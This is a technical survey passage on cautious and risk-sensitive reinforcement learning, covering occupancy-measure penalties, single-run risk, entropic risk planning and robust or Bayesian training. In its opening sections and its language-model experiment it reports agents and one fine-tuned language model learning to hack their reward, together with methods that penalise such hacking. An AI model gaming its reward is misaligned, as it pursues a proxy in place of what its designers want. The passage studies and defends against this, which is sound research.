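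Such conflicts were common. With policies that chose each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its estimated value, a suitable weight existed in all ten seeds of one grid and in no seeds of the other grids. With policies that explored at random 5 per cent of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value, the $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalty had a suitable weight in 60, 40, 30 and 0 per cent of seeds.

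The penalty could still help in those grids, because training could settle on a fourth policy that improves on the trusted one without being the desired one. The result also depends heavily on the trusted policy. One of the four grids was a tomato-watering task, where a suitable weight existed in at most 30 per cent of seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues did very well on their own tomato task, but their trusted policy had learned from the true reward and was only slightly randomised. Opryshko and colleagues used a trusted policy that had learned in a version of the grid without the hack and then stopped learning.

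Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no trusted policy. Whenever an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains one copy of itself with the experience and another without it. It keeps the experience only if it currently estimates that the first copy's return is at least as high as the second's. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in seven tasks. However, it needs initial data free of hacking, and training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the continuous-control tasks. Freezing a reward model learned from the initial data worked equally well in five of the seven tasks.

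### Errors in the discriminator

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator for one policy in the glucose simulator and found that its output was close to the true log ratio. But Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policies still visited places that the trusted policy rarely or never visits, and traced this to the discriminator getting too few training updates per round. When they trained the discriminator more thoroughly and changed nothing else in ORPO, the policy spent much less time in those places.

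In the original results, the glucose policy's median true reward was −113.3 thousand at a weight of $\sigma$, the largest the formula can give. This is well below the trusted policy's −72.6 thousand. The theorem rules this out for an exact maximiser, so the fault must lie in the policy training or the estimated divergence. Training started from the trusted policy, where the penalty is zero, and moved away from it.

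Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated ratio has a constant part and a part that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ samples, so halving the second part takes 16 times as much data. Their guarantee, like that of Barakat and colleagues, covers only the average error, here over the trusted policy's occupancy, so errors can still be large in the rare states where the penalty is needed. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, Liu and colleagues' discriminator flagged no unvisited places for any policy, and they concede that it may have missed rare events.

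### Language models

Fine-tuning a language model with a reward usually treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action that ends the run. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the occupancy measure is the prompt's probability multiplied by the response's probability given that prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the action and occupancy penalties are then identical for KL, χ² and similar divergences. Their experiment on language models therefore compares only χ² with KL.

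The difference was modest at the best weights, 16.94 ± 0.07 for χ² and 16.81 ± 0.27 for KL. But χ² beat the starting model at five of the nine weights tested, and KL at only two. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses with those of the starting model, the χ² models won 52 to 54 per cent of comparisons across all five seeds. The KL models' win rates ranged from 12 to 54 per cent, because one of them had learned to hack the reward.

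One can also treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL penalties are still equal, apart from a factor of $1-\gamma$, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. They expect the penalties to differ once language models hold longer conversations or use tools.

Whether measuring occupancy has an advantage depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools return, the KL penalties still agree. Both policies face the same probabilities for the tools' replies, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio $d/\bar d$. In the switch example, a state that recorded the whole history would give an occupancy KL of 1.82 for the irreversible switch and 3.62 for the harmless button, and the advantage of measuring occupancy would disappear. To keep that advantage,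 the designer would have to measure occupancy on a description of what the agent has changed, such as which files still exist.

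## Risk that averages over runs conceal

The occupancy measure is an average over all the runs a policy could produce, and two policies with the same average can produce very different runs. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 1. One policy flips a fair coin at the start and repeats the chosen action forever. Another flips the coin again at every step. On average, both spend half of their discounted time on each action, so their occupancy measures are identical and any caution function $\rho(d)$ has the same value for both.

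Their returns are very different. The normalised return $(1-\gamma)G$ lies between 0 and 1 here. With a single flip, it is 0 in half of all runs and 1 in the other half, so its variance is 0.25. With a flip at every step, good and bad steps mostly cancel out:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big((1-\gamma)G\big)=0.25\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big((1-\gamma)\gamma^t\big)^2=0.25\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}\approx0.013\quad\text{at }\gamma=0.9.$$

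Per-step variance is the average variance within a run plus the variance between runs, so it is an upper limit on the variance between runs. Both policies have a per-step variance of 0.25, which is $0+0.25$ for the single flip and about $0.237+0.013$ for the repeated flips. A function of $d$ can't separate the two parts.

The same problem affects danger. If the action worth 1 is also the dangerous one, the single flip leaves half the robots permanently in danger and the other half safe. With repeated flips, every robot spends roughly half its time in danger. The expected number of accidents may be the same in both cases, but the difference matters if, for example, a component fails after long exposure to radiation.

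### Why the single flip needs memory

The policies in the first section are memoryless, meaning they choose actions using only the current state. If there is only one state, such a policy has the same action probabilities at every step. It can flip a coin at each step, but it cannot flip once and then repeat the result, because the state doesn't record the result.

For memoryless policies, the occupancy measure $d$ determines the risk. We can recover the policy from $d$ in every state the agent visits, and the policy and the environment together determine the whole distribution of returns. Return variance, CVaR and every other return-based risk measure are therefore formally functions of $d$.

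Risk measures of the return are rarely convex functions of the occupancy measure. Suppose the agent starts in room X or room Y with equal probability and stays there, choosing between the same two actions at every step. One action gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. If the agent always takes the same action, its return has no variance. Averaging the occupancy measures of these two policies gives that of a policy that flips a fair coin at every step in both rooms, and the normalised variance of its return is 0.013. The variance is therefore higher at the average than at either of the original policies, as it would be for a concave function.

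If one policy earns 1 in X and 0 in Y, and another does the reverse, each has a return variance of 0.25. Averaging their occupancy measures also gives the occupancy measure for repeated flips, but this time the variance falls to 0.013. Return variance is therefore neither convex nor concave in $d$, so the guarantees for convex caution functions don't apply to it.

### The occupancy of a single run

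To measure what happens in one run, replace the probabilities in the definition of $d$ with what the agent actually did:

$$\hat d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\in U(s,a)}\gamma^t.$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the set of steps at which the agent used that state-action pair. This single-run occupancy $\hat d$ is random, and its average over runs is $d$. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. For a convex caution function,

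$$\rho(d)=\rho\big(\mathbb E[\hat d]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[\rho(\hat d)\big].$$

The cautious objective underestimates the average caution penalty of a run. Suppose the penalty is the KL divergence from trusted behaviour that uses each action half the time. The penalty is zero for both coin policies when it is computed on the occupancy measure averaged over runs. When it is computed for each run and then averaged, it is $\log2\approx0.69$ for the single flip, because every run uses only one action, and about 0.027 for repeated flips.

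This problem can occur even if the agent has no memory, because the environment's state can record what happened earlier. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) gives an example in which the agent moves from a start state to one of two states that it can never leave. The objective is the sum of the squared state occupancies. If the agent chooses between the two states with equal probability and $\gamma=0.9$, the objective is 0.415 at the average occupancy measure but 0.82 in every run.

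The problem is more serious with the barrier. With a danger limit of 0.2 and $c=0.02$, the delivery robot's best policy takes the wet route on 15 per cent of trips, so its average exposure is 0.15. But exposure in a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and roughly a quarter of runs exceed the limit. Three wet trips at the start are enough to exceed it, because they account for 27 per cent of the discounted time. Any memoryless policy that ever uses the wet route has some chance of starting this way, so its average barrier penalty per run is infinite.

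A robot that counts its trips can avoid this. If it takes the wet route only on its first, eighth and thirty-eighth trips, its exposure is 0.15 in every run, and it still earns 0.66 per step.

### Results for a limited number of runs

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, call the usual objective an "infinite trials" objective because it applies a function to behaviour pooled over infinitely many runs. They compare it with an objective that pools only $n$ runs before applying the function. The two agree for every $n$ with ordinary rewards, but if the function is curved, an agent trained on the infinite trials objective can do badly on the $n$-run objective. Their examples include a trading strategy and a robot trained in a simulator, each of which may get only one run in the real world.

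If the function changes by at most $L$ times the total change in occupancy, they bound the loss from using the wrong objective by

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the length of a run, $S$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. For three states, six steps, $L=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 146 for a single run. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about two million runs. The bound shows how fast the problem fades as runs accumulate, but it doesn't show that the loss is large in any particular task.

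Experiments by Mutti and colleagues show that a policy chosen for its average over runs can do worse in individual runs. In a six-step exploration task with three states, the best agent with memory visited the states equally often in every run. The policy that was best for the average chose randomly in all three states, so some runs were uneven. In a twelve-step imitation task, the agent with memory matched the expert's state frequencies exactly, while the average-based policy sometimes missed. An investment task with a CVaR objective gave a similar result, because the agent with memory could react to earlier gains and losses. Mutti and colleagues chose these tasks to be as simple as possible, so the results don't show how common this problem is.

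Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between scoring individual runs and scoring their average would disappear in tasks that never end. Santos and colleagues show that this depends on how the objective weights time. If all time steps count equally and, under any policy, runs can end up in only one group of states, then every run of a policy eventually has the same frequencies and the difference disappears. It can remain if runs can get stuck in different groups of states. With discounting, early steps keep their weight however long the run lasts, so the difference generally remains even in endless runs. When Santos and colleagues added a little noise so that the agent could always escape, the difference disappeared in the undiscounted tests but not in the discounted ones.

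They also prove a minimum size for the gap. If the function is curved by at least $m$ in every direction, the average over $K$ independent runs exceeds the value at $d$ by at least

$$\frac{m}{2K}\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d(s,a)\big].$$

For a penalty equal to the squared distance from trusted behaviour, $m=2$ and the formula is exact. It gives $0.5/K$ for the single flip and about $0.026/K$ for repeated flips. A company with a thousand robots could therefore reasonably use the average if only the fleet's total exposure matters and the runs are independent. If all the robots download the result of the same coin flip, a thousand runs provide no more averaging than one.

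#### Planning for one run

Measuring each run separately makes the optimisation much harder. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy can reach a given average single-run cost, even when the cost function is smooth and convex. In their proof, an agent passes through one state for each number in a list and either adds the number to a sum or skips it. The cost is the squared difference between the sum and a target.

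Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5 and the target is 4. An agent that includes each number with probability 0.5 gets an average sum of 4, so the cost at the average occupancy measure is zero. But the sum in any one run is 0, 3, 5 or 8, never 4. The agent's average cost is 8.5, whereas always choosing one of the numbers has a cost of 1. Averaging removes the difficult choice of which numbers to include. The efficient algorithms for convex caution therefore depend on measuring cost at the average, and they lose their advantage if the designer cares about each run.

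Santos and colleagues also prove that memory can improve the best possible result, but that an agent with memory cannot improve it further by randomising. In tests with only ten runs per setting, a planner that simulated 4,000 possible futures before each action had a lower single-run cost than the best average-based policy in eight of nine settings and tied in the other. On Frozen Lake, the cost fell from 0.48 to 0.40 for exploration and from 0.05 to 0.02 for imitation.

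### A risk measure on the single-run occupancy

The average single-run cost still allows a few terrible runs if the others are good enough. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, therefore apply the entropic risk measure to the cost of each run. Let $f$ turn a run's occupancy into a cost. The agent minimises

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\Big[e^{\beta f(\hat d)}\Big].$$

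As $\beta$ approaches zero, the objective becomes the average single-run cost. If $f$ is the negative of the normalised return, the objective is ordinary entropic risk on the return. The same formula can therefore measure both return-based risk and the risk of a bad pattern of visits.

Santos and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues' caution objective is risk-neutral in this sense, because its penalty applies to the average occupancy measure. The table shows the difference with the two coin policies, treating the action worth 1 as dangerous.

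| Measure of danger | Single flip | Flip at every step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average exposure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square of the average exposure | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the squared exposure in each run | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Entropic risk of the exposure, $\beta=10$ | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the policies.

#### Running visit counts

The method needs a state that contains everything relevant about the past, so Santos and colleagues add a list of discounted visit counts to it, one for each state-action pair. Each count starts at zero and grows by $\gamma^t$ when the agent visits that pair at step $t$. The loss is zero until a final step $H$, when it equals $f$ of the counts after they are rescaled to sum to 1.

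In this enlarged problem, a policy that uses only the current state can still respond to the past. For example, an agent that has already spent time in danger can be more careful for the rest of the run. The agent also no longer has the reason to change its plan that it had in the wet lobby example, because the counts still include past exposure and entropic risk is consistent over time.

Stopping at step $H$ introduces an error. The steps after $H$ have a total weight of $\gamma^H$. Removing them and scaling up the earlier steps changes the run's occupancy by at most $2\gamma^H$ in total, so its cost changes by at most $2L\gamma^H$. The entropic value can't change by more than the largest change in cost. Santos and colleagues conclude that a policy's distance from the optimum grows by at most

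$$8L\gamma^H.$$

The proof works indirectly, through the best policy for the shortened problem. Comparing the two objectives directly gives $4L\gamma^H$, since the error affects the chosen policy's value once and the optimal value once.

Either bound can require a long horizon. For the imitation test below, with $L=4$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=99$, the published bound is about 12, although the cost can never exceed 2. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require 574 steps. This matters only if the run continues after step $H$.

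#### Tree search

The enlarged problem has too many states for dynamic programming, so the agent plans only from the situation it is in. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible futures from simulated runs. Before every real action, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It starts a simulated run from the current state and visit counts. At each point it tries any action it hasn't tried there before. If it has tried them all, it chooses the action with the lowest value of

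$$\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac1{N(s,a)}\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}\Big)-\theta\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)}}.$$

2. At step $H$, it computes the cost of the run from the final visit counts.
3. It stores this cost with every action on the simulated path.

Here $s$ includes the visit counts, $N(s)$ is the number of simulated visits to $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent chose $a$ there. The $x_i$ are the final costs of those runs. The first term is the entropic risk of these costs, and the second favours actions the agent has rarely tried, by an amount that depends on the constant $\theta$.

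Santos and colleagues prove that, with suitable exploration constants, the estimated value converges to the optimum as the number of simulations grows. The theorem doesn't bound how far the agent is from the optimum after a given number of simulations. In a small problem with ordinary costs, where dynamic programming can find the exact solution, the costs from tree search closely matched those of the best policy.

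### The grid experiments

The main tests used a 10-by-10 grid with 20 squares of difficult terrain. On these squares, the agent got stuck with probability 0.1 per step, and once stuck, it escaped with probability 0.01 per step. Before each action, the agent simulated 1,024 runs.

In the exploration task, the agent had 200 steps to visit the squares as evenly as possible. In the imitation task, it had to match the occupancy of a demonstration that crossed difficult terrain without getting stuck. The table gives the results of 128 runs at each setting, and lower costs are better.

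| Task | $\beta$ | Mean cost | Worst cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploration | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.93 |
| Exploration | 1000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Imitation | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.81 |
| Imitation | 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| Imitation | 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

In exploration, raising $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1000 nearly doubled the mean cost and roughly halved the worst cost. The more cautious agent went to a corner of the grid where it could avoid all difficult terrain. At $\beta=1$, the mean was 0.177 and the agent behaved much as it did at 0.001.

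The imitation results suggest that moderate caution can lower the worst cost with little increase in the mean. Raising $\beta$ from 0.02 to 1 increased the mean cost by only 0.003 and reduced the worst cost by 0.16. Raising it to 500 increased typical costs much more, with the median rising from 0.09 to 0.18. However, each worst cost comes from a single run. An outcome with a 1 per cent probability has about a 28 per cent chance of not appearing in 128 runs, so differences between worst costs are less reliable than differences between means.

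A very large $\beta$ also makes the method almost a worst-case method. At $\beta=1000$, an outcome with probability 0.001 still brings the entropic value to within 0.007 of that outcome's cost. With 1,024 simulations per action, the agent may never encounter much rarer outcomes and so fail to plan for them.

In the imitation task at $\beta=500$, the agent almost completely avoided difficult terrain for the first 40 steps, then visited it more often. Santos and colleagues think this is because getting stuck late has less effect on the discounted occupancy. If someone has to rescue the robot when it gets stuck, delaying the moment it gets stuck achieves very little.

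In a third task, the agent had two resources to bring home, with enemies near the more valuable one. At $\beta=8$ the enemies never defeated it, but in 82 per cent of runs it brought back nothing or only the less valuable resource. The mean cost was 0.16 at $\beta=0.125$, while the median cost at $\beta=8$ was about 0.87.

The grid tests compare different values of $\beta$ but don't include an agent with a caution penalty on the average occupancy measure. They show that the risk parameter works as intended, but not how much a designer would gain by replacing an average-based penalty.

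### How quickly the enlarged problem grows

Visit counts take up little memory. The grid has 100 squares and four movement actions, so a list of 400 numbers covers every pair of square and action. The problem is the number of different lists that can occur. With $\gamma=0.9$, the coin example has two possible lists after one step, four after two, over a million after 20 and about $10^{60}$ after 200.

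Without discounting, there would be only 201 possibilities after 200 steps, because only the number of times the agent chose each action would matter. With discounting, the order matters too. Santos and colleagues state that every history produces a different state in the enlarged problem. This is true at $\gamma=0.9$ and $0.99$, but not at every discount factor. At $\gamma\approx0.618$, where $\gamma+\gamma^2=1$, taking the first action once and then the second twice gives the same discounted counts as taking the second once and then the first twice. Such coincidences are harmless because the agent can treat the two histories identically.

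Tree search avoids listing all these states, but the agent has to run new simulations before every action. If each simulation continues to the final step, one 200-step run of the exploration task requires about 20 million simulated moves. The agent also needs an accurate simulator, which many designers won't have. Santos and colleagues suggest using successor features to extend the method to very large or continuous state spaces.

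### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

If the designer is worried only about the return, the agent doesn't need the full list of visit counts. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* traces the idea of enlarging the state back at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility, which proposed a "summary space". *A Convex Analytic Approach to Risk-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2015) combines an enlarged state of this kind with occupancy measures. "Convex analytic" is an established name for optimising over occupancy measures, as *A dynamic analytic method for risk-aware controlled martingale problems* (2020) explains.

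Their method adds the reward collected so far to the state. An occupancy measure on this enlarged state records how often the agent is in each state with each amount of accumulated reward. At the end of a run the accumulated reward is the return, so this measure contains the whole distribution of returns.

Two steps of the coin example are enough to illustrate this, leaving out discounting. The total reward has these probabilities:

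| Total reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single flip | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flip at every step | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The ordinary occupancy measures are still identical, but the enlarged ones differ. The single flip also no longer needs separate memory. After the first step, the accumulated reward is 0 or 1, which tells the agent which action to repeat. (The state has to include the time step as well, so that the agent can distinguish the start from a first reward of 0.)

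The probability $q(x)$ that a run ends with return $x$ is linear in the enlarged occupancy measure. An expected utility $\sum_x q(x)u(x)$ is therefore linear, so maximising it is a linear program. Maximising the entropic value of the return is equivalent to minimising $\sum_x q(x)e^{-\beta x}$, which is also linear.

For a fixed threshold, the shortfall formula for CVaR is also linear in $q$, but choosing the threshold and the occupancy measure together isn't a convex problem. The designer can instead solve a linear program for each of many thresholds and keep the best result.

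The enlarged problem is exact only if it includes every possible value of accumulated reward. With discounting there can be a huge number of these values, so in practice the designer has to round them. With 100 states, four actions, 50 time steps and 100 levels of accumulated reward, the enlarged occupancy measure has two million entries, compared with 400 in the original. This is still far fewer than the number of possible histories.

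*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still adds the accumulated cost to the state for tasks of fixed length. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) lists similar methods from 2011 to 2021, for both expected utility and quantile-based measures such as CVaR.

Adding accumulated reward to the state doesn't help with dangers outside the reward, but the designer can add the robot's accumulated danger exposure in the same way. The probability that a single run's exposure exceeds the limit of 0.2 is then linear in the enlarged occupancy measure, so a linear program can constrain it. Peak risk requires a separate running total for each danger set. A KL penalty on each run is much harder to handle because it depends on the visit count of every state-action pair.

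## When the caution function or the model of the world is wrong

A designer writes the caution function before the delivery robot starts work, and the function may not fit the building. The exposure limit of 0.2 may be too high, which is an error in the utility. The dry route may sometimes flood, which is an error in the transition probabilities. Or the designer may have watched too few trips to know how often it floods, which is an error from limited data.

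These errors need different remedies. If only the limit is wrong, the robot goes where the designer expected, but the risk is higher than planned. If the transition probabilities are wrong, the robot's occupancy measure changes. More observations of the building correct errors caused by limited data, but they don't reveal the right limit. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish between guarding against a set of possible environments and learning one fixed environment from samples.

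With CAT, a designer who learns of a change early enough can replace the caution function without retraining. The methods below prepare a policy for changes that nobody has identified yet.

### Training against a set of utilities

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* deals with errors in the utility. Let $f_\xi(d)$ be the cost of an occupancy measure when some uncertain parameter has the value $\xi$. For the cautious objective, $f_\xi(d)=c\,\rho_\xi(d)-\langle d,r\rangle$. The designer puts all plausible values of $\xi$ in an uncertainty set $\Xi$ and looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost:

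$$\min_\pi\,\max_{\xi\in\Xi} f_\xi(d_\pi).$$

A common choice for $\Xi$ is a ball, which contains every parameter within some radius of the best guess. When the radius is zero, the problem becomes the ordinary general-utility problem. Constrained learning is another special case.

Suppose the delivery robot's true limit may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2. The barrier $-\log(\delta-p)$ is largest at the smallest $\delta$, so the robot has to plan for 0.1. At $c=0.02$, the formula $p=\delta-2.5c$ gives a wet share of 0.05 instead of 0.15, and the reward falls from 0.66 to 0.62 per step. The robot loses two-thirds of its gain over the dry route's 0.6, but it stays within the limit even if that limit is 0.1, which the original plan would exceed by half.

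The worst case can also depend on the policy. Suppose the designer knows that either the wet corridor or the loading bay is dangerous, but not which. The worst-case penalty is $c\max(p,q)$, which is the peak risk from earlier. At $c=0.5$ the robot divides its trips evenly between the two suspect routes and never takes the dry one, so half its trips use the dangerous route, whichever it is.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. If the true rewards may lie anywhere within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of the written ones, the worst-case reward is

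$$\langle d,r\rangle-\epsilon\,\lVert d\rVert_2 .$$

Uncertainty about rewards therefore acts like a caution function that penalises concentrated behaviour. At $\epsilon=0.5$, the robot takes the wet route on 84 per cent of trips instead of all of them. No radius reduces this share below half, because the ball allows for the same uncertainty in both rewards. If only the wet reward is uncertain and might be 0.5 lower, the robot always takes the dry route.

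### The alternating gradient method

The training method starts with a policy and a value of $\xi$, and repeats two steps:

1. It keeps the policy fixed and takes several gradient steps on $\xi$ to raise the cost. If a step leaves the uncertainty set, the method moves $\xi$ back to the nearest point inside.
2. It keeps $\xi$ fixed, computes the shadow reward from sampled runs, and takes one gradient step on the policy to lower the cost.

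The convergence proof assumes that the cost is strongly concave in $\xi$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. Each policy then has exactly one worst $\xi$, which moves gradually as the policy changes. The worst-case cost is therefore a smooth function of the policy, and its gradient is the gradient of the cost with $\xi$ held fixed at its worst value.

For a ball, a faster version of the first step jumps from the centre straight to the edge in the direction that raises the cost fastest. Its error is at most proportional to the square of the radius, but more training doesn't remove it.

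The theorem assumes strong concavity, which excludes some simple cases. The barrier is convex in the unknown limit $\delta$, although the worst limit is obvious in that case. Costs that are linear in $\xi$, such as those with uncertain rewards, have no curvature, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, even though the framework includes them.

### Why the nonconcave case needs a stabilising term

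Without concavity, a policy can have several locally worst values of $\xi$, and a small change in the policy can switch which one is worst overall. Training may then cycle, as the policy adapts to one value and the search for the worst case moves to another.

The cycling occurs even with a cost of $\theta\xi$, where the policy is a single number $\theta$. The solution is $\theta=\xi=0$. If both sides repeatedly take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, they circle the solution and move about 0.5 per cent further from it with each step.

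The second algorithm in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* adds a penalty for moving far from the current point $(\theta_k,\xi_k)$:

$$f_\xi(d_\theta)+\frac\sigma2\lVert\theta-\theta_k\rVert^2-\frac\sigma2\lVert\xi-\xi_k\rVert^2 .$$

If $\sigma$ is large enough, this modified problem has a single solution. The algorithm finds an approximate solution, makes it the new current point, and repeats. In the $\theta\xi$ example with $\sigma=1.5$, each round reduces the distance between $(\theta,\xi)$ and the solution of the original problem by about 17 per cent if the modified problem is solved exactly. The algorithm also takes a trial step before each real step and uses the gradients at the trial point for the real step, which further reduces the circling.

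The proof also assumes the Minty condition, which requires a solution that the combined gradient step for $\theta$ and $\xi$ never points away from, whatever their current values. This would be difficult to verify for a neural network.

### What a stationary point guarantees

Both algorithms converge to a stationary point, where, to first order, no small change to the policy lowers the cost and no small change to $\xi$ raises it.

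In the strongly concave case, the final $\xi$ is the worst one for the final policy, but the policy can still be poor if it is a neural network. For policies stored as tables, the argument from Zhang, Koppel and colleagues should also apply when runs can start in every state, because the maximum of several convex costs is convex.

In the nonconcave case, the final $\xi$ may be only locally worst. The policy could have a much higher cost elsewhere in the uncertainty set, so the cost at the end of training isn't an upper limit on the cost after deployment.

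A stronger result holds for small problems with known transition probabilities and a cost that is convex in $d$ and concave in $\xi$. The algorithm then optimises over occupancy measures directly, and the worst-case cost of its average output approaches the lowest possible. Halving the bound on the remaining gap takes four times as many iterations.

### Two tests of convergence

The first experiment fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, on PKU-SafeRLHF-10k, a dataset of human preferences about safe and helpful responses. One 7-billion-parameter model scored helpfulness and another scored harm. The cost was the negative helpfulness score plus $\xi$ times the harm score, and the harm limit was 0. The method sampled eight responses per prompt and updated $\xi$ ten times before each policy update.

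Over five random seeds, the cost fell steadily and then levelled off. The researchers report only this curve, without a baseline or separate scores for helpfulness and harm. A lower cost could come from more helpful responses, less harmful ones or a smaller $\xi$. The weight on harm was the only uncertain quantity, so the experiment doesn't test what happens if the harm model is wrong.

The second experiment used an artificial environment with 10 states, 5 actions and $\gamma=0.95$. The agent had to explore so that no combination of 10 features was almost always near zero. The researchers measured this by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\sum_{s,a}d\,\phi\phi^\top$, where $\phi$ is the list of features for a state-action pair. The uncertainty was in a 10-by-20 matrix $W$, which describes how these features depend on 20 underlying ones. Training ran for 300 rounds with five seeds, and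 the cost and the gradient measures again fell and levelled off. The researchers did not compare this agent with one trained without the uncertainty set.

The set in this experiment was too large to be useful. The best guess for $W$ has ten entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the set includes matrices up to a distance of 1 away. Changing a single 1 to 0 gives a matrix at the edge of the set. That change deletes a feature, which makes the smallest eigenvalue zero whatever the agent does. Zero is the worst possible value, so every policy is equally good in the worst case.

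The reported cost is the negative of the eigenvalue, so it can never be above zero. Since it fell during training, it must have ended below zero, so the search cannot have found the worst $W$, even though the curves show convergence. The proof also requires $\sigma$ to exceed a constant whose formula contains $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 8,000 here. The experiment used $\sigma=1.5$, probably far below the required value.

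### Errors in the transition probabilities

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Utility* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had already studied the case where the utility is right but the environment may differ from the simulator. In that version, $\xi$ describes the transition probabilities, so it affects the cost by changing the occupancy measure.

Suppose the dry route floods on up to 10 per cent of trips. The robot's worst-case danger exposure is then $0.1+0.9p$, the same as with the wet lobby. With a limit of 0.2 and $c=0.02$, the robust choice is again a wet share of about 6 per cent, which earns 0.624 per step. The original plan of 15 per cent would again exceed the limit.

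Small errors in the model can matter much more over long runs. If the transition probabilities for each state-action pair change by a total of at most $\epsilon$, the occupancy measure for a fixed policy changes by a total of at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ this bound is 1.98, close to the maximum possible difference of 2. Large changes can occur in the earlier example of the irreversible switch, where an error of one percentage point in how often it trips can change the share of discounted time the machine spends switched on from 1 per cent to half.

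This problem is harder than the one with an uncertain utility, because even a convex utility is generally neither convex in the policy parameters nor concave in the transition parameters. Chen and colleagues use an algorithm with two phases. The first phase repeatedly trains the policy almost to the optimum for the current environment, then makes the environment slightly worse. The algorithm then chooses one of the resulting environments at random. In the second phase, before each policy step, it searches for the worst environment near the chosen one, with a penalty for moving away from it. They prove that the algorithm gets close to a stationary point of the original problem.

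They also give an algorithm that converges to a globally optimal policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ after $K$ iterations. It applies to flat-sided uncertainty sets where the worst transition probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. The worst case is then always at a corner of the set, but the number of corners multiplies with each state, so 100 states with four corners each have about $10^{60}$ combinations. The algorithm works with the nearly worst corners, but finding them may still take a lot of computation.

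The framework can express a hard safety limit by making the penalty infinite beyond it. But the theorem for the two-phase method assumes that the penalty has a bounded slope, so it doesn't cover this case.

### Learning the environment from limited data

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, weight each environment by its plausibility given the data, whereas a worst-case set treats all its environments alike. They start with a prior distribution over the unknown transition parameters and update it with observed transitions. Each environment gives a policy a different occupancy measure and therefore a different loss. They minimise a coherent risk measure of that loss, such as its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. At $\alpha=1$ this is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches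 the worst case.

Suppose staff watch 20 trips on the dry route and see no flooding. If they initially considered every flood rate equally likely, the expected rate is now 0.045, and the average over the worst 10 per cent of the distribution is 0.145. After 200 dry trips, these figures fall to 0.005 and 0.016. The agent becomes less cautious as the data accumulate, without anyone resizing a set.

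A barrier doesn't work with this approach. After 20 dry trips, there is still a 0.9 per cent chance that the flood rate exceeds 0.2. If it does, every policy breaks the limit, so they all have an infinite average penalty. The designer has to use a penalty that stays finite beyond the limit, and the theory assumes that its slope is bounded.

Dynamic programming generally fails for this objective, so the method uses policy gradients. For CVaR, each update samples environments from the current distribution, computes the policy's loss in each, and averages the gradients from the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest losses. With $T$ updates and $r$ sampled environments per update, the remaining gradient is of order $T^{-1/2}+r^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many updates and four times as many environments per update.

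With a fixed dataset, the guarantee covers only stationary points. As the data grow, the best policy under this objective approaches the true optimum if the true environment belongs to the family of models the designer chose. If that family leaves out flooding, for example, more data won't correct the omission.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake with 5 or 50 observed transitions, repeating each test on 50 datasets. The worst-case baseline was a robust form of Q-learning, which allowed any transition probabilities within a given KL divergence of the best estimate. The table shows the average discounted cost, where lower is better.

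| Method | 5 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best estimate only | 37.06 | 33.34 |
| Worst case, radius 0.05 | 37.94 | 34.37 |
| Worst case, radius 1 | 35.22 | 32.92 |
| Worst case, radius 20 | 36.26 | 32.86 |
| Bayesian average | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| Bayesian CVaR, worst 50% | 33.10 | 32.76 |
| Bayesian CVaR, worst 10% | 32.85 | 32.74 |
| Optimal policy, environment known | 32.50 | 32.50 |

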